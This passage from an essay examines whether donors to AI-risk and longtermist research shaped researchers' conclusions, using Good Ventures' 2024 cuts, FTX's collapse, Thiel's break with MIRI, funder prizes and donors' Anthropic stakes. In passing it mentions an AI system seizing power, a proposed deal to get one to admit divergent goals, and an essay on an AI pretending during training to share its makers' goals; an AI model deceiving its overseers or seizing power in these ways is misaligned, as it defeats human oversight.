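If donors selected strictly for agreement, their institutes would not have employed Thorstad, Cremer and Kemp. Thorstad challenged a basic premise of many longtermist arguments, which is that humanity is passing through a uniquely dangerous period, after which the risk of extinction will fall to almost nothing and stay there. He thinks there is little evidence for this. If he is right and the danger stays high, people who escape one catastrophe will probably soon meet another, so preventing the first is worth much less than longtermists suppose.

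He wrote papers on such problems at the institute and also gave talks to effective altruists. Pierson and Gibert, who broadcast his criticisms, started their podcast with a grant from effective altruists. There were also prizes for contrary arguments. All this is strong evidence against a ban on disagreement, but weaker evidence against a preference for agreement.

One protected critic changes a small field more than a large one. In the toy case, suppose a funder guarantees a post to one of the ten researchers on the unpopular side. After three rounds, that side makes up 24% of the field instead of 11%. If each side starts with a hundred researchers, one guaranteed post raises the unpopular side's final share only from 11% to about 13%. Longtermist philosophy was a small field when Thorstad joined it, so one critic there mattered more than one would in AI safety today.

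Headcounts also understate a critic's influence, because one good paper can change the minds of many people who disagree with its author. The toy case doesn't include this effect. Donors who wanted to protect a weak theory would be unlikely to pay a capable philosopher to look for its flaws.

But donors may also select among critics. Pierson and Gibert rate Thorstad among the best critics of effective altruism, perhaps because he "seem[s] pretty sympathetic" to many of its ideas. Thorstad admires the movement's work on global poverty and gives to some of the same charities. MacAskill's offer on the forum was for "engaged and in-depth" criticism. These are reasonable standards, but a funder is less likely to think that a critic like Crary, who believes the whole movement protects the rich, meets them. A funder can therefore be open to criticism of longtermism while being much less open to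 criticism of philanthropy.

Three critics are too few to show what usually happened to people with their views. That would require knowing how many others applied for similar posts, and one cannot tell from Thorstad's success whether one critic applied or fifty.

### Data that could test the model

Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, apply the idea of industrial selection to technology companies. They argue that companies can fund earnest academics with favourable views without interfering in their work, and that the resulting publications help those academics get prestigious jobs. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) looks for signs of this in published work. Across five topics, it finds ties to industry in 49% of the research, and unusually many in work on how people share misinformation. Research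 on that topic puts more of the blame on users than on the platforms.

Someone could compare funded and unfunded papers on existential risk in the same way, by topic and conclusion. But the social media study can't definitively show that industry redirected anyone's attention, because companies may have funded people who had already chosen that topic. Published papers also leave out researchers who dropped out, whom the model includes.

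Rejected applications would be far more informative. A grantmaker could give outside researchers its old applications, both funded and rejected. One group of readers would record what each applicant believed about longtermism at the time. A second group would judge the quality of the work without knowing who had received grants. If longtermists received grants more often than equally good applicants with other views, the funder was selecting for the view as well as for quality.

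The researchers would then need to find out where the applicants worked five and ten years later, and what they believed by then. It would be better to compare applicants who only just succeeded with those who only just failed than to compare all the winners with all the losers, because the winners were probably stronger to begin with. The researchers could identify the close cases from separate judgements by several assessors, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund already collects.

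The model assumes that people keep their views and only the number of people holding each view changes, so applicants' beliefs matter here as well as their careers. If unsuccessful applicants mostly left and successful ones stayed without changing their minds, selection would be the better explanation. If applicants became longtermists at the same rate with or without a grant, that would support persuasion as the explanation. If only those with grants became longtermists, the money would be changing minds, which is a more serious charge than selection.

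Even complete files would miss people who never applied because they expected to fail. Researchers could survey doctoral students about which topics they had considered and why they had dropped any of them. They could also follow the people who lost support when Good Ventures withdrew from several areas in 2024, and see who kept working on the same questions.

Awarding some grants by lottery would be the cleanest test of whether money selects ideas, and it would also reduce that selection. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto suggest that funders consider distributing some research money this way. Most such schemes first remove proposals that fall below a basic standard, then choose among the rest at random, so applicants' views could not affect the draw. If the losers stayed in the field as often as the winners, the grants were not what kept people there.

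## Did the ideas change when the money did?

Funders rarely award grants at random, but donors sometimes start or stop giving for reasons that have little to do with the research. Economists call such events natural experiments because they change one condition and leave much else the same. If researchers' ideas depend on their donors, those ideas should start to change soon after the funding does.

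A change of topic is much weaker evidence that money influenced a researcher's beliefs than a change of conclusion is. A biologist who loses a grant to study shrimp may take one to study chickens only because they need a salary. But if the biologist decides after losing the grant that shrimp can't suffer, the money may have affected what they believe.

### Good Ventures drops some causes

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes", together less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one programme. It also planned not to take on new causes for the time being. It wrote that its leaders were stretched too thin and wanted to concentrate on work they felt "more bought in" to. It said the decision was its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff, and did not reflect on the value of the grantees' work.

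A small cut to a foundation's giving can be a large loss for a field. If Good Ventures was giving $600 million a year, a 5% cut would be $30 million, more than four times what MIRI spent in any year from 2022 to 2024.

The announcement didn't name the sub-causes, so grantees and onlookers pieced together a list. It included wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, some work by the rationality community around Yudkowsky, and digital minds, the study of whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration. Alexander Berger described digital minds as a possible new area that Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore, so Good Ventures was mostly declining to start funding it.

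The budget for farm animals stayed the same size, so money that would have gone to shrimp went to other farm animals. Some of the dropped work was itself about AI. The changes were therefore not simply a shift of money from animals to AI.

Moskovitz then spent hours answering critics on the movement's online forum. (His comments now appear as anonymous, but the replies address him by name.) The most persistent critic was Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong and a conference venue in Berkeley. Habryka suspected that "limited capacity" was a euphemism. He guessed that Moskovitz and Tuna hadn't been convinced by some of the work, and worried about their reputation and about causes that looked weird.

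Moskovitz first replied that the point about reputation and weirdness was basically right, although he thought the burden fell on the whole movement, not just on the couple. He later withdrew the remark because he thought readers had misunderstood it. He had meant not only bad publicity but also stress and the drain on energy, attention and political influence, which he considered scarcer than money.

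Moskovitz also explained why he couldn't avoid these problems by letting someone else choose the grants. In 2019 the couple had funded a group that later supported a controversial San Francisco prosecutor. People in the city blamed Moskovitz, although the grant was for unrelated work and he hadn't voted for the prosecutor.

The comments he didn't withdraw are more informative. He wrote that he preferred to leave potential value on the table, and that he no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationality community "even if it seems to have positive EV", meaning that he expected it to do more good than harm. On insects, he said he could be convinced but hadn't been yet. So he doubted some of the arguments, but he was also prepared to stop funding work he thought was probably worthwhile, which a donor who funds whatever the best argument supports wouldn't do.

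Moskovitz added that he didn't trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough either. Staff research had led the couple to AI, but this time the donors overruled one of the staff's interests.

Habryka objected that the policy did more than shorten a list of causes. He called it "blacklisting various specific methods, associations or conclusions" that people might reach while working on the donors' own goals. Another participant in the discussion gave an example. Suppose that researchers want to stop an AI system from seizing power, and conclude that people should offer it something it wants in return for admitting that its goals differ from theirs. To design such a deal, the researchers need to know what, if anything, the system wants, so a project on AI safety becomes a project on digital minds. A funder who supports safety but refuses to support digital minds makes that conclusion harder to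 follow up, even without telling the researchers what to think.

Moskovitz accepted that he had generalized, because he couldn't know every grantee. He also conceded that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions", but said he hadn't intended it and would try to reduce it. He was relying on Habryka's account of how Open Philanthropy's staff felt, which he trusted more than his own impression. Even so, the concession is stronger evidence of discouragement than the fears Cremer and Kemp's reviewers expressed, because it comes from the donor. If the staff who recommend grants become cautious, applicants may never learn that a donor's preferences contributed to their rejection.

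Habryka was not a neutral witness. Good Ventures' decision had made his organisation ineligible for grants, and he thought Open Philanthropy's giving as a whole was bad for the world. In a later discussion, he said Open Philanthropy was very reluctant to fund American policy groups that were even slightly right of centre. Another participant called this false, and others pointed to older grants, such as one in 2021 to a criminal justice project at the American Conservative Union.

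An announcement by Berger on 1 October 2025 partly supports Habryka. Berger wrote that Good Ventures was now open to funding digital minds, a wider range of right-of-centre work on AI policy, and a few smaller areas such as futurism, some of it case by case. Good Ventures must therefore have been turning down some right-of-centre work, even if Habryka overstated how much. Berger didn't think the change was big, since Open Philanthropy was by then working more with other donors. He didn't mention wild animals or invertebrates.

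Some of the affected groups found other money. Good Ventures had paid for much of the work on invertebrates and wild animals at Rethink Priorities, an effective altruist research group. The Navigation Fund, which gives away the fortune of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, agreed to support the group's insect programme through 2026. In late 2024, the group's other invertebrate projects and its work on wild animals had no secure funding. It had replaced some of the money lost for its research on digital minds, but had no long-term funding commitments for that work.

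Habryka had argued that odd questions like these first drew donors such as Tallinn, Buterin and McCaleb to the field. Moskovitz found this counterintuitive and suggested that Habryka treat the loss of a funder as evidence about how attractive the ideas were, instead of concluding that the funder was wrong. McCaleb's support for the insect programme is a small point in Habryka's favour. But the two were arguing about which ideas appeal to donors, and an idea's appeal to donors doesn't affect whether it is true.

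Interest in digital minds kept growing while Good Ventures stayed out of the field. In April 2025 Anthropic announced a research programme on the welfare of its own models, six months before Good Ventures changed its position. On this topic the donors seem to have followed the field at least as much as they led it.

Within months, the cut had therefore changed which projects had money. It is much harder to find anyone whose conclusions changed. Rethink Priorities looked for new donors for the same work, and Habryka argued for his views at greater length than before. But anyone who quietly stopped believing that shrimp welfare matters had little reason to announce it, and sixteen months is a short time for beliefs to change.

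### FTX's money arrives and disappears

The FTX Future Fund lasted nine months. Its staff resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. The money disappeared because a cryptocurrency exchange had failed, not because anyone had shown that the fund's philosophy was mistaken, so of the funding shocks this one is the clearest test of whether the ideas changed with the money.

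FTX's collapse affected more than its own grantees. Open Philanthropy paused most of its new longtermist commitments, then resumed with a higher standard because many more projects now needed its money. Moskovitz later recalled that FTX's arrival had felt like the start of a period with many large funders. After the collapse, he became fixated on the lack of them. He also found that outsiders saw him as another follower of Bankman-Fried's worldview. FTX's failure therefore helped make Moskovitz more cautious, so the 2024 withdrawal is not a fully independent test of whether the ideas changed when the money did.

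The work that ended included political spending. Protect Our Future, a political action committee that Bankman-Fried financed, had spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a researcher who ran for Congress in Oregon on a platform of preventing pandemics. Flynn lost the primary in May 2022, and the committee shut down after Bankman-Fried's fortune collapsed.

Other recipients outlasted the fund. Manifold, which runs an online prediction market, had received a grant from it. Manifold was still operating in 2024 and had never received money from Open Philanthropy. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, had received $6.5 million from FTX's foundation, according to FTX's bankruptcy lawyers. In May 2023, six months after the money had gone, the center published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global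 priority. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, and it was probably the most widely reported statement of the argument up to that time.

FTX's bankruptcy is a poor test of whether the argument for AI risk needed its money. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, nineteen days after the bankruptcy, and millions of people began to use a machine that could hold a conversation. This made AI risk so much more popular that it hides any decrease caused by losing FTX's money. The Center for AI Safety also had grants from Open Philanthropy, so it never had to manage without a technology donor.

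The order of longtermist priorities hardly moved. AI and engineered pandemics were at the top before FTX started giving, while it gave and afterwards.

Career advice did change. While FTX was rich, many effective altruists thought the movement had plenty of money and too few people to use it well, so they discouraged members from earning to give. One active member wrote in 2024 that they had given this advice but changed their mind sharply after 2022 and largely regretted giving it. Another worried that the movement had trained more AI safety researchers than it could now pay.

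The advice changed within a year of the funding changing, but this isn't a sign of motivated reasoning, because how useful another donor would be depends on how many there already are. A hospital with plenty of money and too few nurses should recruit nurses, but if its largest patron goes bankrupt, it should look for new patrons. Checking whether conclusions changed with the funding is only informative for those that don't depend on the size of the budget, such as whether future people count as much as present ones or how likely AI is to kill everyone.

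### Thiel and MIRI part ways

Thiel's break with MIRI is the oldest case, and it concerns a conclusion of that kind. In December 2013, MIRI announced that he would match every gift it received until 15 January 2014 and give three dollars for each dollar from new large donors. According to MIRI's donor list from November 2021, his foundation had given less than $500 since the start of 2015. His support must therefore have ended, or nearly ended, during 2014.

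Thiel has explained the break as a reaction to MIRI's growing pessimism. In the Oxford Union talk transcribed in *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends*, he says he reconnected with people from the institute by 2015 and felt they were no longer pushing AI as fast. He thought the institute had become an "escapist Burning Man camp" and had gone "from transhumanism to Luddite". He considered his suspicion confirmed in April 2022, when Yudkowsky wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve AI alignment and should aim to die with slightly more dignity.

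This explanation for why Thiel stopped giving doesn't fit well with his own dates. He had already stopped by the time he remembers noticing the change, and Yudkowsky's post came about eight years too late to be the reason. Thiel may have noticed the change earlier than he remembers. He may also have lost interest for ordinary reasons and found a better one later, in which case his explanation is also a post hoc justification.

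If MIRI had been softening its message to keep Thiel, it should have sounded more hopeful while he was funding it. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) contains a transcript of an October 2013 meeting between MIRI's leaders and Karnofsky, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, then a young AI researcher. Karnofsky began by admitting that he and the other two often talked about MIRI's decisions and thought, "That's a bad strategy." Asked what MIRI was doing and why, Yudkowsky started from the view that civilisation was handling AI badly. MIRI published a summary of the meeting on 13 January 2014, two days before Thiel's matching offer ended.

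So MIRI was publicly pessimistic when it had the most reason to keep Thiel happy. Thiel may never have read the summary, and the staff could have sounded more cheerful in private. But a group adjusting its opinions for a donor would probably have started with what it published.

MIRI did change in other ways during these years. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Luke Muehlhauser, executive director from 2011 to 2015, made the organization more professional, improved its reputation with donors, and built better relations with effective altruists and AI researchers. MIRI also focused more on research, and it sold the Singularity Summit to Singularity University after the 2012 event.

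Thiel had helped start the Summit and was still a donor when MIRI gave it up, so these changes don't look like attempts to please him. They fit much better with the wishes of people like Karnofsky, who had complained that MIRI lacked support from experts. The hope of future grants may therefore have influenced how MIRI worked, and Open Philanthropy did begin to fund it in 2016. The evidence for that kind of influence is better than the evidence that any donor changed MIRI's opinion of the danger.

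A later change in MIRI's funding is harder to interpret. Its donor list credits Open Philanthropy with a total of $14.8 million in November 2021 and $15.9 million in April 2026, so its largest institutional donor gave it little more than $1 million in over four years. In the same period MIRI's public message became much harsher, and Yudkowsky began calling for an international treaty to halt the race for superintelligence. Perhaps MIRI spoke more freely because it no longer expected large grants, or perhaps the pessimism put Open Philanthropy off. AI was also improving very quickly, which would alarm someone with Yudkowsky's beliefs whoever was paying him. MIRI could afford to do without large grants from Open Philanthropy because of the anonymous cryptocurrency investor's gift in 2021.

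Thiel's hostility grew long after he stopped giving. In the August 2024 podcast transcribed in *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*, he told Joe Rogan that he didn't like effective altruists or "the luddites", but that "this time around they are winning the arguments". He meant that people found the frightening story about AI far more compelling than the hopeful one, and he expected governments to respond by regulating or banning AI. He also said he would probably want to become a luddite too if the best story Silicon Valley could tell was that humans were headed for the glue factory like horses.

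By 2025 Thiel was describing the disagreement in religious terms. That June he told Ross Douthat of the New York Times that the Antichrist would take power by talking constantly about Armageddon and existential risk. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer* quotes the first of his private lectures that September: "the Antichrist is a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like Yudkowsky or the climate activist Greta Thunberg. In the next lecture, according to Reason (2025), he called Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who argue for a world government to stop science. Fortune (2026) explains that in his theory such people don't know what they are serving.

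Thiel's theory is stranger than his 2007 argument against a world state, but the politics are much the same. His position hardly changed in these years, while Yudkowsky's changed a great deal.

Thiel was among MIRI's most important early donors, and he now regards its main policy proposal as the work of the Antichrist's helpers. This is strong evidence against the idea that he bought a conclusion. It is weaker evidence that MIRI could have managed without any rich donor, because other donors had replaced his money several times over, and MIRI needed only the pessimists among them to be willing to fund it.

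### Prizes for changing the funder's mind

Funders have twice offered prizes for arguments that would change their views on AI. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund published its estimates and invited anyone to shift them, with prizes from $15,000 to $1.5 million. It put the chance of an existential catastrophe from losing control of artificial general intelligence at 15%, assuming someone builds such a system by 2070. An argument that moved the estimate below 7% or above 35% would earn $500,000, and one that moved it below 3% or above 75% would earn $1.5 million. The fund offered similar prizes for changing its forecast of when such systems would arrive.

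The contest was the most generous attempt to pay for criticism of the case for AI risk, and its terms rewarded disagreement in either direction. The fund also asked a panel of outside forecasters to judge entries, which offered some protection if its own staff were too stubborn to be persuaded. But the fund never awarded the large prizes, because its donor's money ran out when FTX collapsed a month before the deadline.

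Open Philanthropy held a smaller contest on nearly the same questions in 2023, with $225,000 for six essays. The two first prizes, worth $50,000 each, went to direct challenges to its views:

- Basil Halperin, Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish argued from interest rates. People who expect AI to make them very rich soon, or to kill them soon, have less reason to save. Borrowers would then have to offer more to attract savings, and long-term interest rates would rise. Rates were low, so investors apparently expected neither.
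- Quintin Pope attacked an analogy with human evolution. Some pessimists fear that an AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its good behaviour, as human abilities outran the drives that evolution had given people. Pope replied that humans leapt ahead because each generation could pass on what it had learned, and that AI training has no similar leap waiting to happen.

The other winners were mostly sceptical too. David Wheaton estimated a less than 1% chance that an AI would, by default, pretend during training to share its makers' goals. Michael Cohen argued that systems trained to imitate people probably wouldn't cause extinction. Alex Bates argued that an average estimate of the risk can mislead, because the danger may be tiny in most plausible futures and enormous in a few. Zachary Freitas-Groff looked for comparable historical events to help estimate the odds.

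Open Philanthropy clearly rewarded some people who disagreed with it, but there is no public sign that the essays changed a grant. Its spending on AI kept rising, and $225,000 is less than 0.14% of what it committed to AI in 2024. Its staff could have read the essays carefully and still disagreed, especially as rapid progress in AI was making sceptical forecasts harder to defend.

A prize also affects a field less than a salary does. It pays someone once for an argument they have worked out, often in their spare time, whereas a fellowship pays them to spend the next three years looking for more. A funder that gives prizes to sceptics and jobs to believers will hear good objections and still end up with a field full of believers. Checking whether Open Philanthropy avoided this would mean finding out how many of the winners and serious runners-up later applied for longer grants, and what happened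 to their applications.

### What moved, and a better comparison

In these cases, changes in funding quickly affected which projects survived, who could hire and what career advice young people received. Opinions about the danger of AI or the moral status of shrimp didn't visibly change. MIRI became more pessimistic after losing a donor who disliked pessimism, and Good Ventures' grantees kept defending the causes it had dropped. This is more consistent with donors choosing which existing views to fund than with donors buying conclusions.

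The evidence is weaker than four cases would suggest. FTX's collapse affected both the first prize and Moskovitz's later caution, so those three events are connected. In most cases another rich donor soon replaced part of the missing money, and nobody could observe how the ideas would have changed without any funding. The people easiest to find are also those who stayed in the field and kept talking.

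FTX's bankruptcy offers a better comparison that nobody seems to have used. In its last months, the fund approved some grants that it paid before 11 November 2022 and others that it had not paid by then. Whether a project got its money depended partly on paperwork and dates, which had little to do with its quality or its author's opinions. Researchers could ask people in both groups what they were working on three or four years later and how likely they then thought an AI catastrophe was, and compare the answers with their original applications.

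The answers, like a study of rejected applicants, would help show whether funders had chosen people who already held these views or the grants had changed their minds. The researchers would have to record who found a replacement grant and who later returned money to the bankruptcy estate, because both would make the groups more alike.

The 2024 withdrawal allows a similar comparison within a single organisation. Rethink Priorities employed some people to study farmed insects and shrimp, and others to study causes that Good Ventures continued to support. Colleagues share an office culture and often a general philosophy, so they make a fairer comparison than strangers. An anonymous annual survey could record how much moral weight each group thinks an insect deserves. Ideally the first survey would have taken place before June 2024, but the researchers' earlier publications could supply some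 of the missing answers.

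## Did the ideas serve the donors' interests?

Critics who call the case for AI risk a motivated justification need to say what the donors wanted from it. They have suggested at least five motives, and each would lead to a different pattern of giving.

| Possible motive | What such a donor would fund | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the value of AI shares | Work that makes AI look powerful and fit to sell | Campaigns to slow or stop AI |
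| Winning rules that burden rivals | Laws that big companies can afford and small ones can't | Laws that cost the donor's own companies most |
| Making a large fortune look deserved | Widely admired causes, under the donor's name | Odd causes and anonymous gifts |
| Drawing attention from present harms | Distant dangers, but not the harm the donor's industry does now | Research into that harm |
| Believing that technologists matter most | Technical research by people like the donor | Laws and campaigns that leave the decisions to others |

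The financial motives are the easiest to check, because investments have dates.

### The donors' shares in AI companies

All four donors have held stakes in AI companies, either personally or through their own firms. Each became interested in AI risk before acquiring a stake.

| Donor | Earlier interest in AI risk | Company | Year of stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thiel | Gift to MIRI, 2006 | DeepMind | 2010 or later |
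| Tallinn | Meeting with Yudkowsky, 2009 | DeepMind | 2010 or later |
| Tallinn | The same | Anthropic | 2021 |
| Moskovitz | First AI safety grants, 2015 | Anthropic | 2021 |
| Bankman-Fried | Gift to MIRI, 2021 at the latest | Anthropic | 2022 |

A financial stake can't have caused a belief its owner already held, but it can make the belief harder to give up. Suppose a doctor becomes convinced that a new drug works and then buys shares in its maker. If a later trial goes badly, she has a financial reason to look for faults in it.

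Anthropic shareholders would have a financial reason to believe that the world is better off with a safety-minded company building the most powerful AI, so that belief deserves particular scrutiny. They would have little financial reason to believe that AI will kill everyone.

Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* reports that Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million, but worried that "this is proliferation", since one more competitor might speed up the AI race. He turned down a board seat and argued for giving it to Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's former director, who had moved to Open Philanthropy, because he wanted someone on the board who shared his worries. Tallinn invested even though he thought the company might do harm, so the investment is poor evidence that he was cautious.

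Moskovitz became a nonvoting observer on Anthropic's board. Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, quotes a New York Times story in which he says, "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing." He adds that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. In early 2025 the couple moved their stake, now worth billions of dollars, to a nonprofit so they wouldn't profit from selling it.

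Moskovitz's transfer of his shares to a nonprofit in early 2025 is a rough test of his motive. If he had been funding AI safety to raise the value of his own shares, the transfer removed that reason, yet Coefficient Giving's AI commitments doubled that year and are still rising. He may still care about the share price, though, if he wants the nonprofit to have more to spend. His spokesman wouldn't name the nonprofit, so outsiders can't check who controls it or what it funds.

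FTX, Bankman-Fried's company, made by far the largest investment relative to his giving. It put $500 million into Anthropic, according to Fortune (2025), nearly four times what the FTX Future Fund reported in grants and investments for all its causes. The bankruptcy estate sold the stake in 2024 for $884 million to help repay customers. These amounts don't show whether he hoped to profit from AI or wanted a careful company to win the race, since either motive would explain the investment.

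### Friends and relatives

Personal ties can bias a grant even when the people making it own no shares in the recipient. When Open Philanthropy announced its 2017 grant to OpenAI, it disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. He joined OpenAI's board that year and stayed until 2021.

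The Amodeis left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, with money from Tallinn and Moskovitz. Karnofsky, now married to Daniela Amodei, works there too. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that he led work on the latest version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle the risks of more powerful models. Amanda Askell, another Anthropic employee, was once married to MacAskill.

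These ties give good reason to doubt that Open Philanthropy judged OpenAI as it would have judged a company run by strangers. They are a weaker explanation for Karnofsky's views on AI risk. He already knew Dario Amodei in 2011, when both were sceptical of MIRI, so their friendship began before he held those views. The friendship may explain why OpenAI in particular got the money.

### What a shareholder would want

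Tallinn's recent statements are hard to reconcile with a wish to raise Anthropic's share price. In December 2026 he told the BBC that he expects "extinction in the next few years" if people don't keep AI under control, and asked for a halt to AI training. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*, reports that he also saw a step in the right direction when the Trump administration stopped the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models. An investor who cared mainly about returns would be unlikely to welcome that decision.

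However, a shareholder loses almost nothing by asking for a moratorium that no government is about to impose. Grants are better evidence than such requests. Tallinn's published priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include speed limits and veto committees for AI, as well as the liability laws and off-switches he has long favoured. Most of these would raise AI companies' costs or delay their products.

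Moskovitz's grants are less clearly at odds with a shareholder's interests. Coefficient Giving's largest recent AI grants went to technical research, which AI companies can use. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to stop the development of more powerful AI. Transformer reports that she accuses Coefficient of refusing her group money "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient is Transformer's main funder, so the outlet had some reason to leave the accusation out. Coefficient's staff could also have turned PauseAI US down because they thought its campaign wouldn't work. The law explains part of the preference for research, since an American private foundation such as Good Ventures can't pay for election campaigns and can do little to support lobbying.

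Thiel, who wanted faster progress, comes closest to the predicted pattern. But most of the field's growth came after he stopped giving, so his interests can't explain much of it.

### Rules that burden rivals

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists because they wanted people to drink less and the bootleggers because they wanted customers. Some critics think calls for AI regulation work the same way, with sincerely worried people making the public case and the largest AI companies supporting it for their own gain.

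Safety laws could plausibly favor large companies over start-ups. If a law costs every developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue loses 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $50 million loses 40%. If donors were acting on this motive, we would expect them to support laws that apply to everyone and have high fixed costs.

SB 1047, a California bill from 2024, applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which spared nearly every start-up. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which FTX's foundation and Open Philanthropy had both funded, co-sponsored it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it.

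Much of the industry has since spent heavily against such laws. Leading the Future, a group of political action committees, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. Executives would have no reason to spend so much fighting such laws if they expected the laws to protect them from competitors, though they might still welcome a mild national law that overrode stricter state ones.

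Transformer reports that Anthropic took the other side, giving $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safety regulation, including Bores. Its employees gave $401,250 to the campaigns of Bores and three other candidates. A company that already tests its models carefully may gain from a law that forces competitors to do the same. So a financial motive for supporting regulation is implausible for the industry as a whole but remains possible for Anthropic and its investors Tallinn and Moskovitz.

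Even Tallinn's proposed halt might help Anthropic in one way. He told the BBC that current models could stay in use during a moratorium, which would protect the companies with the best ones from competition by newer models. But Anthropic's investors are paying for years of expected growth, and a halt to training would remove much of the reason to expect it.

Self-interest may be easier to detect in the details of a rule than in support for regulation. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits based partly on how well a model predicts text before the later training that teaches it skills such as coding. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, answered that a company could make its model look worse on this measure without weakening the model. He also argued that a cap based on prediction alone would push companies to do more of the later training,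 which may be riskier. He supported this with OpenAI's own figures, according to Dina. His objections may well be right, but both men work for companies that would have to follow the rule. A funder of independent research could help by paying someone else to choose the measure.

### Warnings as advertisements

Critics respond that when donors and companies warn that a product could end civilisation, they are also telling customers and investors that it is extraordinarily powerful. Dina notes that some people dismiss stark predictions about AI as hype of this kind.

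Anthropic's IPO, its first public sale of shares, shows that investors will buy despite such warnings. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, points out that the prospectus included apocalyptic warnings about AI. The sale raised $81.3 billion, the most ever. Companies list dangers in a prospectus partly so that investors can't later sue them for hiding one, so it isn't an ordinary advertisement. Still, if talk of extinction doesn't put buyers off, it harms an AI shareholder less than one might think.

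The advertising explanation works better for companies than for the donors' early gifts. In 2009, when Tallinn first met Yudkowsky, neither had an AI product to promote, and MIRI has never sold one. The explanation also works better for some warnings than for others. A company that wanted to advertise would stress the power of its models and its skill in handling them, but it wouldn't want donors to pay for campaigns to stop training altogether.

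The explanation risks becoming impossible to disprove. If warnings count as advertising, silence as concealment and support for regulation as an attack on rivals, nothing a donor does could count as evidence of sincerity. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, economists could test one part of the explanation by comparing the share price just before and after prominent warnings, and just before and after serious proposals to restrict AI. If warnings raised the price and proposals lowered it, donors who funded only warnings would be open to suspicion, and those who also funded efforts to restrict AI much less so.

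### Reputation, present harms and importance

Dates can't confirm or rule out the remaining motives. Thiel, Tallinn and Moskovitz all worked in technology and were rich before they took up AI risk, so each could have wanted from the start to look deserving, distract from his industry's faults or feel important.

AI risk was a strange choice for a donor who mainly wanted to look deserving and be admired. Berger told Smith that people had found Coefficient's interest in it "really weird" ten years earlier, and that he considers weirdness a drawback. A hospital or an art museum would have been a safer choice. MIRI's largest supporter, an anonymous cryptocurrency investor, gets no public credit, and neither do Moskovitz and Tuna for whatever their undisclosed nonprofit supports.

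Bankman-Fried fits this motive better, because his reputation for generosity helped his business. But he got that reputation by promising to give his money away, and the promise would have impressed people whichever causes he chose. Donors may also want to feel, privately, that they deserve their wealth, as Crary suggests when she says longtermism gives ideological cover to the rich. Grant records could not confirm or rule out that private motive.

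One possible motive for funding work on AI risk is to distract from present harms that the donors' own businesses may cause, such as misinformation on Facebook or surveillance with Palantir's software. Coefficient's $1 billion for GiveWell's health programmes doesn't count against this motive, because providing mosquito nets doesn't draw attention to harms caused by technology companies. None of Coefficient's main programmes deals with social media, as we would expect if the motive were real. But Coefficient looks for causes that other funders neglect, and social media already attracts plenty of research. Berger gave Smith a similar reason for not spending more on American democracy.

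In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published survey experiments, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, on whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from present problems such as bias and misinformation. Reading about catastrophe made participants more worried about it but no less worried about present problems. The experiments measured public opinion, so they don't rule out competition for research money, where a grant for one subject may well leave less for another.

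If the donors wanted to feel important, we would expect them to prefer technical solutions. Coefficient's AI grants partly fit that prediction. So does Karnofsky's argument, which Transformer quotes, for helping companies do more to reduce risk in ways "that don't slow them down", since this approach keeps engineers in charge. Tallinn's priorities fit less well, because courts would apply his liability laws and his veto committees could overrule engineers. Programmers may also prefer technical proposals simply because they understand them better than legal ones.

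Of the five motives, this one is probably the most compatible with the record. It was present from the start, it doesn't require anyone to lie, and it could make an argument more attractive without making anyone richer. But it could also have led technologists to dismiss AI risk, because Andreessen's picture of them as people who will save lives if nobody delays them is at least as flattering.

### Money from the companies under study

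When most of the field's money came from fortunes made in Facebook, Skype and cryptocurrency, the donors' stakes in AI companies mattered little to its budget. Much of the new money is likely to come from people who own shares in the AI companies that researchers want to examine.

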